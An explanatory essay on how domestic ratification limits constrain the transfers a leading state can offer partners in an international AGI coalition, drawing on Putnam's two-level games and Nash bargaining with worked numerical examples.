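# Domestic ratification limits on transfers to partners in an AGI coalition

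## What coalition partners would be paid, and in what form

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that could do nearly all the work people now do for pay. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has used two definitions. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines AGI as one or more models that match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drops the word "cognitive" and adds that the system must do the work more cheaply than human experts.

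Several researchers have proposed that states build AGI together, usually with the United States in the lead. An AGI coalition is a group of states that jointly fund, build or govern such a project. Its members would have to divide the gains, and the leader might have to offer some of them transfers to join. A transfer is anything of value that one member passes to another, such as money, chips or a seat on the board. Governments cannot promise whatever they like, because legislatures have to fund or authorise many transfers, companies have to cooperate, and voters may object. No AGI coalition has come before a legislature, so the evidence on what a leader could get approved is indirect.

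### The surplus

A state's outside option is what it would get if it stayed out or if the deal failed. The coalition surplus is the value of the joint project minus the sum of the members' outside options. With *V* for the value of the project and *d* for each member's outside option:

*S* = *V* − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint project is worth 100, the leader could get 70 alone, and each of two partners would get 5 by staying out. The surplus is 20. The partners need at least 10 between them to join, and the leader can give them up to 30 before it would do better alone. If a rival project offers each partner 10, the leader must give them at least 20 in total, and the surplus falls to 10.

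In practice, the two sides' outside options depend on each other. In the 2026 note, Forethought argues that countries outside a solo American project would have little control over AGI or its benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment". That makes staying out look very bad for a partner. But a partner that supplies essential equipment can make going alone look worse for the United States by threatening to withhold the equipment or sell it to China.

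### Why a leader would pay

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) lists what American allies could bring. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the lithography machines for advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Japan and South Korea hold other parts of the supply chain. Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long experience of sharing intelligence with Washington. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. Allies could also share the cost, which Belfield puts at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and spread the debt over several governments' balance sheets.

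These resources give the allies some leverage, since they could in principle pool them in a project without the United States. Belfield points to reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could form the core of such a project. But he is skeptical of this threat because East Asian allies depend on American protection against China, which he doubts they could replace.

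A leader may also compensate partners to gain legitimacy, even under little pressure. In 2025, Forethought studied the example of Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but found that they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get. By then, the United States had already committed itself to a shared system. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a network alone would have undermined that. Forethought judges that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, which would suggest larger transfers to partners.

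### Six forms of transfer

The form of a transfer determines who at home bears the burden, and some of those people will notice sooner than others. Much of what follows on this point is inference from how each kind of transfer works, since nobody has yet made one inside an AGI coalition.

The familiar example of a **cash** transfer is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States financed Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War. Taxpayers bear the cost, and an appropriation gives opponents a figure to quote. Borrowing makes the cost a little less obvious. Belfield expects governments to fund an AGI project largely through debt, with pressure to raise taxes or cut other programmes coming later. In the project designs described below, partners mostly pay into a common fund at the start rather than receive cash.

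**Chips and computing capacity.** The transfer is often just permission to buy. The "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration published in its last days, sorted countries into three groups for the export of advanced AI chips and the storage of model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Such permission costs the treasury nothing and gives chipmakers a market, but when chips are scarce, domestic buyers wait longer or pay more. Few voters would notice this, though cloud companies and security officials would. A data centre built abroad is easier to notice, because some district at home did not get it. Permission to buy can also be insecure. The Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025.

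**Access to models.** In the pilot phase of Belfield's project, users in every participating country could query the new model through an API, which lets them send requests while the model stays on the project's computers. The operator has to supply the computing time and watch for misuse, but it can also slow the service, offer an older model or cut a partner off. Access is therefore probably the easiest transfer to defend at home, though partners will value it less because the operator can withdraw it.

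**Weights and know-how.** A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without its developer. Belfield's alternative to API access is to send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each partner country. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. Developers would lose exclusive control of their main asset, and the whole country would bear the security risk, since nobody can recall a copied file. A theft from a partner's data centre would attract a great deal of public attention, even if the handover had attracted little.

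**Shares of revenue or equity.** Forethought's 2026 design reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models (the most capable of their time) without permission. The note mentions no payment for these shares. If investors bought the other 90 percent at a single price, the United States would provide about 58 percent of the capital (52/90) and receive 52 percent of the shares. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, the gap between those two percentages would be worth about $58 billion, and it would not appear in any budget as a payment to foreigners. Future taxpayers would bear the rest of the cost as profits went abroad, as would the shareholders of any AI company whose business the project absorbed. That cost could become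 very visible if the profits were large.

**Votes in the governing body.** Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1 percent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percent from other members. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent. Giving partners votes costs no money, but it limits what presidents and legislators can do, and the public can immediately understand the objection that foreigners could block an American decision about an American technology.

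Cash and metered access leave the leader about as strong relative to its partners as before. Model weights, know-how and votes change that balance, so partners may insist on them and security officials at home are likely to resist. A very large and irrevocable share of revenue could also change the balance.

### What the main proposals promise

The most detailed offer is "Intelsat for AGI", the design in Forethought's 2026 note. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. Half the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States. Every founding government would hold a kill switch for the data centres and, if technically feasible, one part of the encrypted weights,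 so that the United States could not simply take over the project once it succeeded.

The partners' votes would give them less influence than they appear to. The United States would hold 52 percent, enough to settle ordinary matters alone, while the other eight founders would hold 15 percent together, an average of under 2 percent each. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the second condition, so under it the United States could override all eight partners with the support of other shareholders holding just under 15 percent of all votes.

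Forethought puts political feasibility first among its criteria and defends the American majority on that ground. It adds that the project must be in the American interest and that Americans must see it that way, and it concedes that investing $1 trillion in a single project might be politically difficult. The body of the note does not discuss Congress or ratification, although the proposal takes the form of a treaty. The 2025 study does describe how Intelsat won approval. The Defense Department preferred a private system because it feared that legislation would take too long. The administration went to Congress anyway, and the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created a company, COMSAT, with a mandate to work with other nations. Half of COMSAT's shares went to the telecommunications carriers, which gave the industry most affected a stake in the result. Talks with foreign governments began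 only after that, so American negotiators had a mandate from Congress before they made any promises.

Belfield's design, a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, offers partners less. They would get API access or licensed copies of the weights, but he thinks they probably would not get votes. The United States would inform and consult them, and they could withdraw if they disliked the result. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which three tiers of partner countries receive technology, subcontracts and places in the delivery queue according to what they pay. He expects "extensive public debate in several countries" and recommends oversight by Congress and the courts, but does not work out which transfers would need legislative approval. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy and safety, but below both a private and a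 purely national project on feasibility. He would raise the investment in steps, with a decision on a new cluster every one to two years, so governments would have to seek funding repeatedly. Each request would be smaller, but opponents would have more chances to stop the project.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) draws a parallel with Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about peaceful uses. O'Keefe's coalition is primarily regulatory. Its members would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share benefits with other states to compensate them for the burden of regulation. Partners would thus receive transfers in return for restraint, whereas in Belfield's proposal they receive them in return for contributing to a common project. Domestic approval came up in a podcast about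 the essay, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), which covered the plan's feasibility at a time of "congressional stagnation".

Under another model, open global investment, foreign governments, funds and citizens would buy shares in one or more AGI companies, most likely American, instead of relying on a joint government project. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. Private capital would replace most public money, so legislatures would have much less to appropriate. The host would also collect most of the tax on profits, which should make it easier to win support for the arrangement there but harder elsewhere. Some government approval would still be needed. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can already block foreign stakes in sensitive companies, and investors could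 rely more on the host's promises if Congress wrote them into law.

### Two tables

Under all these designs, governments make promises to each other that they need other people's help to keep. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) gave political science its standard description of this situation. It pictures a national leader at two tables, where a move that makes sense at one may be foolish at the other. At the first table, the leader bargains with foreign leaders to reach a tentative agreement (Level I). At the second, legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers decide whether to accept it (Level II).

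Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic (Level II) decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect. A two-thirds vote of the US Senate counts, and so does a trade union's willingness to go along with an austerity programme. Publicity alone can prevent a deal. Putnam notes that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to exchange arms for hostages, but the talks collapsed once they became known. Under a formal rule that applies in every case, the domestic side can accept or reject the deal, but any change it makes reopens the talks abroad.

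Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where the leading Western economies and Japan tried to restart growth after the first oil shock. Helmut Schmidt of Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of national product. Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980 from the controls that had held them down. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. Schmidt acted reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus. American officials occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. In Tokyo, an official from the finance ministry, which had opposed the stimulus, attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics",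 while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

The other governments worried throughout about whether Carter could deliver. Putnam calls this danger involuntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise because people at home refuse to approve it. This had happened after the Kennedy Round of trade talks, when Congress declined to abolish a customs valuation method that American negotiators had agreed to give up. After the Bonn summit, Congress kept obstructing the decontrol of oil prices. Carter acted by administrative means in April 1979, on a schedule that ran to October 1981, past the date he had accepted there. Germany and Japan had carried out their side more than six months before he acted.

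Putnam concedes that it is hard to prove what the three governments would have done without the Bonn summit. Bonn was also an easier case than an AGI coalition would be, because no country paid another. Each leader promised a policy at home that some of his own officials wanted for domestic reasons. A transfer sends something abroad, so its supporters have to come from groups that gain by sending it. Chipmakers are an obvious candidate when the transfer is permission to export. It is harder to say who would support transfers of cash or votes. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terminology, is the set of all agreements that would win approval there, and a deal can go through only if it lies inside every party's win-set.

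## How a ratification limit narrows the possible deals

A deal has to lie inside every party's win-set, so Putnam expects agreement to be more likely when the win-sets are large. If they do not overlap, the talks fail. Before the Falklands War, for example, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each one for domestic reasons.

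Whether a transfer agreement is possible depends largely on two amounts. The leading state's ratification limit is the largest transfer of a given kind that would win approval at home. The partner's minimum is the smallest transfer that would persuade it to join. If the limit is below the minimum, there is no deal, even if both countries would gain from one.

Some recent models of AI agreements leave this problem out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies pacts to restrain AI development, treats each government as a single player that chooses whether to pause or advance. Refusing a pact leads to an unrestrained race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states as the players, though it acknowledges that "countless nested games" take place inside each nation, and that a party facing an election every four years may put short-term choices ahead of the country's long-term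 interest.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam groups the causes under domestic preferences and coalitions, political institutions, and the tactics of the negotiators.

The less people at home expect to lose without an agreement, the fewer agreements they will accept. For this reason, Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets, and so to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. An American who believes the country could build AGI alone would see little reason to pay anyone to help.

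The range of deals a country can ratify also depends on how its domestic interests disagree. On some issues, everyone wants roughly the same thing and disagrees only about how hard to push for it. In the Panama Canal talks, the less rent American negotiators promised, the better their chances in the Senate. A cash transfer to a partner would probably work the same way. Other issues set one domestic interest against another, and a divided country can then have a larger win-set than a united one. Putnam shows this with two unnamed policies, which could be two ways of paying a partner. Suppose 45 percent of legislators would vote for a deal paid in chips but against one paid in cash, another 45 percent would do the reverse, and the last 10 percent would vote for either. Both offers would then pass with 55 percent. If instead 90 percent would accept only chips and 10 percent would accept either,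 a cash offer would get 10 percent and fail.

Only some of the people with an opinion on a deal take part in ratification, and groups that bear concentrated losses tend to have the most influence. Publicity can also bring in people who care little whether the talks fail, which shrinks the win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified. Putnam thinks this reduced the room for compromise on both sides of the Panama Canal talks.

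Voting rules turn these preferences into a limit. Suppose legislators' maximum acceptable transfers are spread evenly between 0 and 24. Half would accept a transfer of 12, so the limit under simple majority rule is about 12. It falls to 8 if approval takes two-thirds of the votes, and to 4.8 if it takes four-fifths. A stricter rule can also strengthen a group's bargaining position. Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, found that a group could win a larger share of the surplus by adopting a supermajority rule, but at the risk that a minority would reject a beneficial agreement. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, modelled two groups dividing a fixed surplus and found that a group's total share rises with its supermajority threshold and does not depend on its size. The University of Utah's account of that work, *Rules for effective intergroup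 bargaining*, gives the example of a treaty with Mexico that needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators of the time, which made it harder for Mexico to play the American states off against each other.

Other institutions enlarge the win-set. A leader with a disciplined party can count on support for a wider range of agreements. After Congress refused to carry out part of the Kennedy Round, the Trade Act of 1974 guaranteed later trade agreements a straight yes-or-no vote. The act also set up committees of private companies to advise the negotiators, which confronted interest groups with the consequences of their demands.

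Negotiators can also change the limit, though they have mixed motives, because a larger win-set at home makes agreement easier but gives the other side more to ask for. A leader who wants to enlarge it can use internal side payments, which are benefits given to domestic groups in return for their consent. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects, among other inducements, to get the Panama Canal Treaty through. In the imaginary legislature with a two-thirds rule, raising the limit from 8 to 12 means winning over the sixth of the members whose maximums lie between the two. Side payments to members whose maximums are already above 12 are wasted. Putnam makes the same point about concessions from abroad, which should be judged by the votes they change at home, not by their total value to the country. A partner that places orders with factories in a wavering senator's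 state might do more for ratification than one that makes a larger payment into the common fund.

Foreigners can also change the other side's win-set directly. In 1977, Italian unions and left-wing parties strongly opposed the International Monetary Fund's first demands for austerity in Italy. The Fund's negotiator consulted them and rewrote the proposal to emphasise long-term investment and recovery, without dropping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed when factions within the party quarrelled.

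Finally, a leader can refuse a deal that the country would accept. Putnam cites evidence that in 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could accept those reservations. Woodrow Wilson refused them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The range of possible deals can therefore be much narrower than the overlap between the win-sets.

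### One partner and one limit

In this example with invented numbers, a joint project is worth 100. The leader, A, could get 60 alone, and a partner, B, could get 10 by staying out, so the surplus is 30. Without a transfer, A would get 95 from the project and B only 5, perhaps because most of the companies and data centres are in A. B would then be better off staying out.

B therefore needs a transfer of at least 5, and A can pay up to 35 before it would do better alone. Any transfer in that range leaves neither side worse off than its outside option, and a transfer of 20 splits the surplus equally, with each side gaining 15.

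Now suppose that A's legislature will approve at most 12. The possible transfers shrink to those between 5 and 12. Predicting which of these the two sides would choose requires a theory of bargaining, and the standard one is from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and set out conditions that a solution should satisfy. For example, the two should not settle for one agreement when another would make both better off, and they should gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. He proved that the only agreement meeting these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal.

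For a transfer of *t*, A gains 35 − *t* and B gains *t* − 5. The product of these gains is largest when *t* is 20. If the limit is 12, the product is still rising at that point, so the two sides settle on 12. A then gains 23 and B gains 7.

| Ratification limit | Transfer agreed | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | no deal | 0 | 0 |

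As the limit falls from 20 to 5, A's gain doubles. When it falls from 5 to 4, the deal collapses and the whole surplus of 30 is lost, although A could have afforded a transfer of 35. The Schelling conjecture, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the claim that a negotiator constrained at home gets a better deal abroad, provided a deal is still possible. It may not hold in practice. Hug and Koenig (2002) noted that a set of case studies found hardly any general support for the simple version of Putnam's theory.

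In symbols, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the outside options of A and B, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be what they would hold in the project before any transfer, and let *L* be the limit. B's minimum is *m* and the most A could afford is *M*:

*m* = *d*₂ − *w*₂  and  *M* = *w*₁ − *d*₁

The difference between *M* and *m* equals the surplus *S*. If B needs a positive transfer, a deal requires:

*m* ≤ *L*  and  *m* ≤ *M*

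Nash's solution is then the smaller of *L* and (*m* + *M*)/2.

Once the limit is below that midpoint, some of B's bargaining power stops being useful. Suppose B can threaten to withhold equipment, which would cut what A could get alone from 60 to 40. The surplus rises to 50, and an equal division would now require a transfer of 30. But if A's legislature still approves no more than 12, B gets 12. The threat helps B only if it convinces A's legislators that going alone would be worse than they had thought and they raise the limit in response.

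B's alternatives also affect whether a deal is possible. If a rival project raises B's outside option from 10 to 18, the minimum transfer B will accept rises from 5 to 13, just over the ratification limit. A and B then fail to agree, even though a deal would still produce a surplus of 22.

The starting division also matters, and the design of the project can change it. If B began with 12 of the 100 instead of 5, through cheap shares or contracts for its companies, it would need no further transfer. A would give up 7, more than the 5 that B needed as an explicit payment. Legislators in A might still find this easier to accept if it never came before them as a payment, but the redesign would gain nothing if they counted it as one.

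### Payment in kind, and separate limits

The example so far assumes that a transfer is worth as much to B as A loses by making it. That is roughly true of cash, but B may have less use for chips of the wrong type or access to a model that A can switch off. Suppose B values each unit transferred in kind at half of what A loses by giving it up. B then needs at least 10 units to make up the 5 it is short, so with a limit of 12, the transfer must be between 10 and 12. Nash's solution is again 12, but B gains only 1 while A still gains 23, so 6 of the original surplus of 30 is lost. In general, if each unit is worth *λ* to B, a deal requires *λL* to be at least *m*. With a limit of 12, *λ* must be at least 5/12, or about 0.42. With no limit, *λ* could be as low as 1/7, and A could still transfer enough units without losing from the deal.

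Nash gives an example of the same kind of waste in a trade without money. Bill and Jack swap small possessions, and in Nash's solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over reduces their total gain, but it is one of the few ways Bill can give Jack more. If they could also use money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack the difference. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would get 9. A leader who cannot get cash approved is in Bill's position and may have to hand over things that the leader values more than the partner does.

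Payment in kind can also help the leader. If B cannot buy advanced chips anywhere else, it may value permission to buy them far more than A loses by granting it. In that case *λ* is above 1, and a transfer within a modest limit is worth more to B than the same amount in cash.

A legislature may well set a different limit for each kind of transfer. Suppose that A can get approval for 2 in cash and 10 in chips, and that B values the chips at half their cost. A can spend 12 in total, as before, but B receives at most 2 + 5 = 7. This is still above its minimum of 5, so a deal is possible and B gains at most 2. If the cash limit fell to zero, the chips would deliver exactly 5 and B would have nothing to gain by joining. With *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on for the limits on different kinds of transfer, and *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on for what a unit of each is worth to B, the condition is:

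*λ*₁*L*₁ + *λ*₂*L*₂ + … ≥ *m*

A must also have the resources for whatever combination it uses. In this example, one more approved unit of cash helps B as much as two more approved units of chips.

Fixed limits like these are most likely if each domestic group controls its own issue. In Putnam's example, the Law of the Sea negotiations, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. He argues that if each group can set the national position on its own issue, the resulting package is almost sure to be unacceptable abroad. A negotiator who can trade between the groups has more room. In an AGI coalition, the negotiator might get security officials to accept more chip exports in return for keeping the model weights at home. The cash and chip limits would then depend on each other, and the figure of 7 would be too low.

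### An uncertain limit

Neither side is likely to know the limit exactly. Suppose that both know only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. B makes one demand, the legislature votes, and if the vote fails there is no second chance. The probability that a demand of *t* passes is (20 − *t*)/20, so B's expected gain is:

(*t* − 5)(20 − *t*)/20

B's expected gain is largest at *t* = 12.5, which has only a 37.5 percent chance of passing. B could ask for 5 and have a 75 percent chance, but it would gain nothing even if the vote succeeded. At 12.5, B can expect to gain about 2.8 and A about 8.4, so more than half of the surplus of 30 is lost on average. If both sides had known that the limit was 10, the middle of the range, they would have settled on 10 and lost none of the surplus.

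The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If A could make a single final offer, it would offer B the minimum of 5, and the chance of success would rise to 75 percent. In general, when B makes the offer, it chooses *t* to maximise (*t* − *m*) multiplied by the probability that the limit is at least *t*.

This version assumes that B loses nothing if the vote fails, but B may have turned down a rival's offer in the meantime. Suppose B would lose 4 if the vote failed, and that it puts the chance of ratification at 80 percent. Its minimum then rises from 5 to 6, because an 80 percent chance of gaining 1 offsets a 20 percent chance of losing 4. Putnam observes more generally that doubt about whether one side can deliver makes the other demand more. The larger demand is then harder to ratify. He adds that a partner has reason to pretend to doubt, since that may get it a better offer.

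A leader therefore wants the partner to believe that the current offer is certain to pass and that anything slightly more generous is likely to fail. Putnam calls a win-set with this shape "kinky". Before the Bonn summit of 1978, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the Germans, and Carter later discussed his domestic political problems privately with Schmidt. He convinced Schmidt that he could not decontrol oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. This took some effort because, as Putnam found, the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged each other's domestic politics.

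### Several partners under one limit

An AGI coalition would probably need more than one partner, and a single limit might apply to all the transfers combined. Suppose A can transfer at most 12 in total, and three possible partners need 5, 6 and 8 to join. A can include the partners that need 5 and 6, for a total of 11, but it cannot combine either of them with the partner that needs 8. If A wants two partners, it has to leave out the one that needs 8, even if that partner makes the chips.

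If the chips are essential, A can take the chipmaker alone and leave out the other two. It would have 4 to spare, which is too little to bring in anyone else. A limit of 13 would admit the chipmaker and the partner that needs 5, and it would take 19 to admit all three. With A as member 1 and the partners it wants as members 2 to *n*, their minimums have to satisfy:

*m*₂ + *m*₃ + … + *m*ₙ ≤ *L*

A coalition is possible when this condition holds, but A still has to choose which one to form. The best choice depends on how much each partner adds to the project as well as on the transfer it requires, so the partners that would accept the smallest transfers can easily be the wrong ones.

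Even the partners that get in would gain little. The minimum payments to the two cheaper ones would take up 11 of the 12, leaving a gain of 1 to divide between them. If they insisted on equal payments, each would have to receive 6, which would use up the limit exactly. The partner that would have joined for 5 would then gain 1, and the other would gain nothing.

However, the limit might not apply to the total. If A's legislature voted on each partner separately and was willing to spend up to 12 on each, all three transfers would fit within the limit. Legislators probably wouldn't ignore the running total, especially with cash, but they might if the transfers were of different kinds and went through different committees.

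The minimums can also depend on each other, because a country's outside option may change when others join. Economists who study environmental treaties have long worked on this problem. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes their usual starting point, which is that no institution can force a sovereign country to join, so membership has to be voluntary and the agreement self-enforcing. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. A ratification limit can stop a coalition from growing even when an outsider would gain by joining. In the example, the chipmaker would be glad to join for slightly more than 8, and A might be glad to have it, but A cannot get the payment approved.

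### Which assumptions carry the results

The minimum payments must fit within the limit if partners reject any deal that leaves them worse off than staying outside the coalition and the legislature rejects anything above a fixed amount. This result requires few other assumptions, but predicting the exact division of the surplus requires many more.

One of Nash's conditions is that removing options the two sides would not have chosen makes no difference. A limit of 25 therefore has no effect in the example, where the two would have agreed on 20 anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a different set of axioms and reached a solution in which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained from any possible deal. Under this solution, a limit of 25 lowers B's best possible gain from 30 to 20, so the agreed transfer falls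 from 20 to 17 even though nobody was going to ask for more than 25. With a limit of 12, the transfer is about 10.7, slightly below the most A's legislature would have approved.

Another assumption is that the two sides divide what is left after each receives its outside option. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that economists had often done this naively. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it, and in their experiment this prediction performed well against the conventional one. Suppose that A and B are equally patient and get nothing while the talks continue. They would split the 100 evenly, except that A can leave and get 60, so B has to let A have 60 and keeps 40. A then transfers 35 to B, instead of the 20 under Nash's theory. A limit of 12 reduces the transfer to 12 under either theory,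 but B loses 23 under this one and only 8 under Nash's.

The weakest assumption may be that the legislature treats its vote as a final choice between the deal and the status quo. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that most models assume this, although a rejection in trade and peace talks often reopens the negotiation. If legislators in A know that B would join for 5, they might vote down a transfer of 12 that they would have accepted as a last offer, and wait for B to come back with a smaller demand. The limit then depends on what they expect to happen after a rejection. Putnam had noticed this possibility and suggested that it might explain Senator Lodge's opposition to the Versailles Treaty.

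Humphreys also objects to the assumption that each side cares only about its own share. In the settings he studies, the ratifier has no effect on the outcome if that assumption is exactly true, but can affect it if the assumption is even slightly false. The assumption would be noticeably inaccurate for AGI, because a catastrophic accident would harm both countries however they had divided the profits, and legislators in A might object to how powerful a transfer of model weights would make B, even if it did not reduce A's own share. Two offers that left A with the same share could then have quite different chances of approval, so a single number would not describe the limit.

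## Formal models of domestic constraint, and tests of them

In the two-country example, a lower ratification limit gave the leader a better deal, as the Schelling conjecture predicts. Schelling introduced the idea with wage talks between managers and unions, then extended it to governments. In the passage Humphreys quotes, a president negotiates under a law that Congress will not have time to change, and so has "a firm position that is visible to its negotiating partners".

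For this to work, the partner has to know about the law, believe that it will stay in force, and still prefer the deal it allows to no deal. Talks on an AGI coalition could easily run past a congressional election, so a partner might reasonably doubt that today's limit is final.

### When tied hands help

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, turned Putnam's two tables into a formal model to study uncertainty about the limit. The domestic ratifier sets the least it will accept and then votes yes or no. If the uncertainty is only between the two countries, the constraint may or may not improve the terms, but it does not make ratification difficult. If the uncertainty is about domestic politics itself, the vote can fail. Even so, a constrained negotiator may expect to do better than an unconstrained one. In the earlier example, the leader could expect to gain about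 8.4 with an uncertain limit but nothing without a limit, because a partner able to make one final demand would have asked for 35.

Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, model a government that wants a trade agreement and a legislature that has to approve it. Without an election, the government can win concessions abroad by pointing to a hawkish legislature, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. With an election, the government can no longer predict exactly what the legislature will accept. Greater division between government and legislature then makes ratification more likely to fail and the expected agreement more protectionist, and the government loses influence over the foreign country. The exact predictions depend on how the model represents bargaining. It uses Nash's solution, and Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise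 at the International Table*, argues that this version leaves out some compromise one should expect.

Partners' parliaments can also limit what their governments agree to. In *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, Tarar (2001) allowed for limits on both sides and found that when everyone knows the constraints, a highly constrained negotiator gains at the expense of one whose constraint is low or medium. Under incomplete information the opposite can happen, and in one equilibrium the two sides take so long to agree that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, Iida (1996) found that constraints on both sides lead to fairly equal bargains. So if the US Congress and a partner's parliament were equally hard to satisfy, neither government should expect much advantage from its own legislature.

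In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) point out that formal ratification is rare and that leaders often worry more about voters. In their model, a foreign power proposes terms to a country led by either a hawk or a dove. The country then holds an election, and the winner may try to renegotiate. The dove would accept any of the three possible deals, but the hawk prefers no deal to the one with the largest concessions.

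Melnick and Smith conclude that the Schelling conjecture holds only under certain assumptions about how voters judge their leaders. Retrospective voters ask whether the deal was better than no deal, while prospective voters ask what each candidate could get after the election. Prospective voting can give a hawk a reason to sign a bad deal, because only the hawk can credibly threaten to walk away from it later, which makes the hawk more useful to voters. A hawk may also reject a good deal before the election, because voters expect the foreign power to demand more from a dove if nothing has been signed. Partners in an AGI coalition would have to consider these electoral incentives if an American president known to be tough on allies suddenly offered generous terms.

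In Humphreys's own model, the ratifier can reject a deal in the hope of a better one. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and every agreement also needs the ratifier's consent. The players lose from delay, and all of them, including the ratifier, prefer any agreement to none. Humphreys finds that the ratifier usually helps the negotiator whose offers it prefers, whereas on the usual account a ratifier with these preferences should have no influence.

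Humphreys's simplest case is the division of a dollar, where the ratifier receives a small part of the home negotiator's share. If a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents today to both negotiators, and the foreign negotiator makes the first offer, the home side gets about 47 cents. If the ratifier is more patient and values that dollar at 98 cents, the home side gets about 83 cents by Humphreys's formula, because the foreign negotiator has to offer enough to stop the ratifier from waiting. An American legislature in no hurry for an agreement could strengthen the president's position in the same way.

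A patient ratifier can also hurt both negotiators. In another of Humphreys's examples, two very impatient negotiators bargain over two issues. To satisfy the ratifier, one of them makes a concession on an issue where it especially hurts the other. Their payoffs fall from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7.

Humphreys finds that a negotiator benefits from an extreme ratifier on issues where the two countries disagree, but not on issues where they agree. Suppose an American president and the partners disagree about money but want the same safety rules. A Congress stingier than the president would improve the American terms. If Congress instead wanted different safety rules, the partners could win its consent by conceding on safety, but the president would gain nothing from the concession.

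The assumption that failure hurts the ratifier is doubtful for AGI, since some senators may expect the United States to do well alone. If so, Humphreys's result does not apply, and the senators' limit again works like the fixed ceiling in the earlier example.

### Treaties with many members

Environmental economists have studied how large a coalition can become when outsiders also benefit from its work. A small version of their standard model shows how a ratification limit changes that size. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution removed is worth 1 to every country, and removing *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone removes 1 unit. Each member of a coalition of *k* countries counts the benefit to all *k* members, so it removes *k* units.

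In a coalition of three, each member gets 11.5. If one leaves, the other two cut back from 3 units to 2, and the one that left still gets 11.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. A coalition of four is unstable, since each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. Transfers between the members cannot fix this, because the four have 56 to share and would need 62 to keep everyone in.

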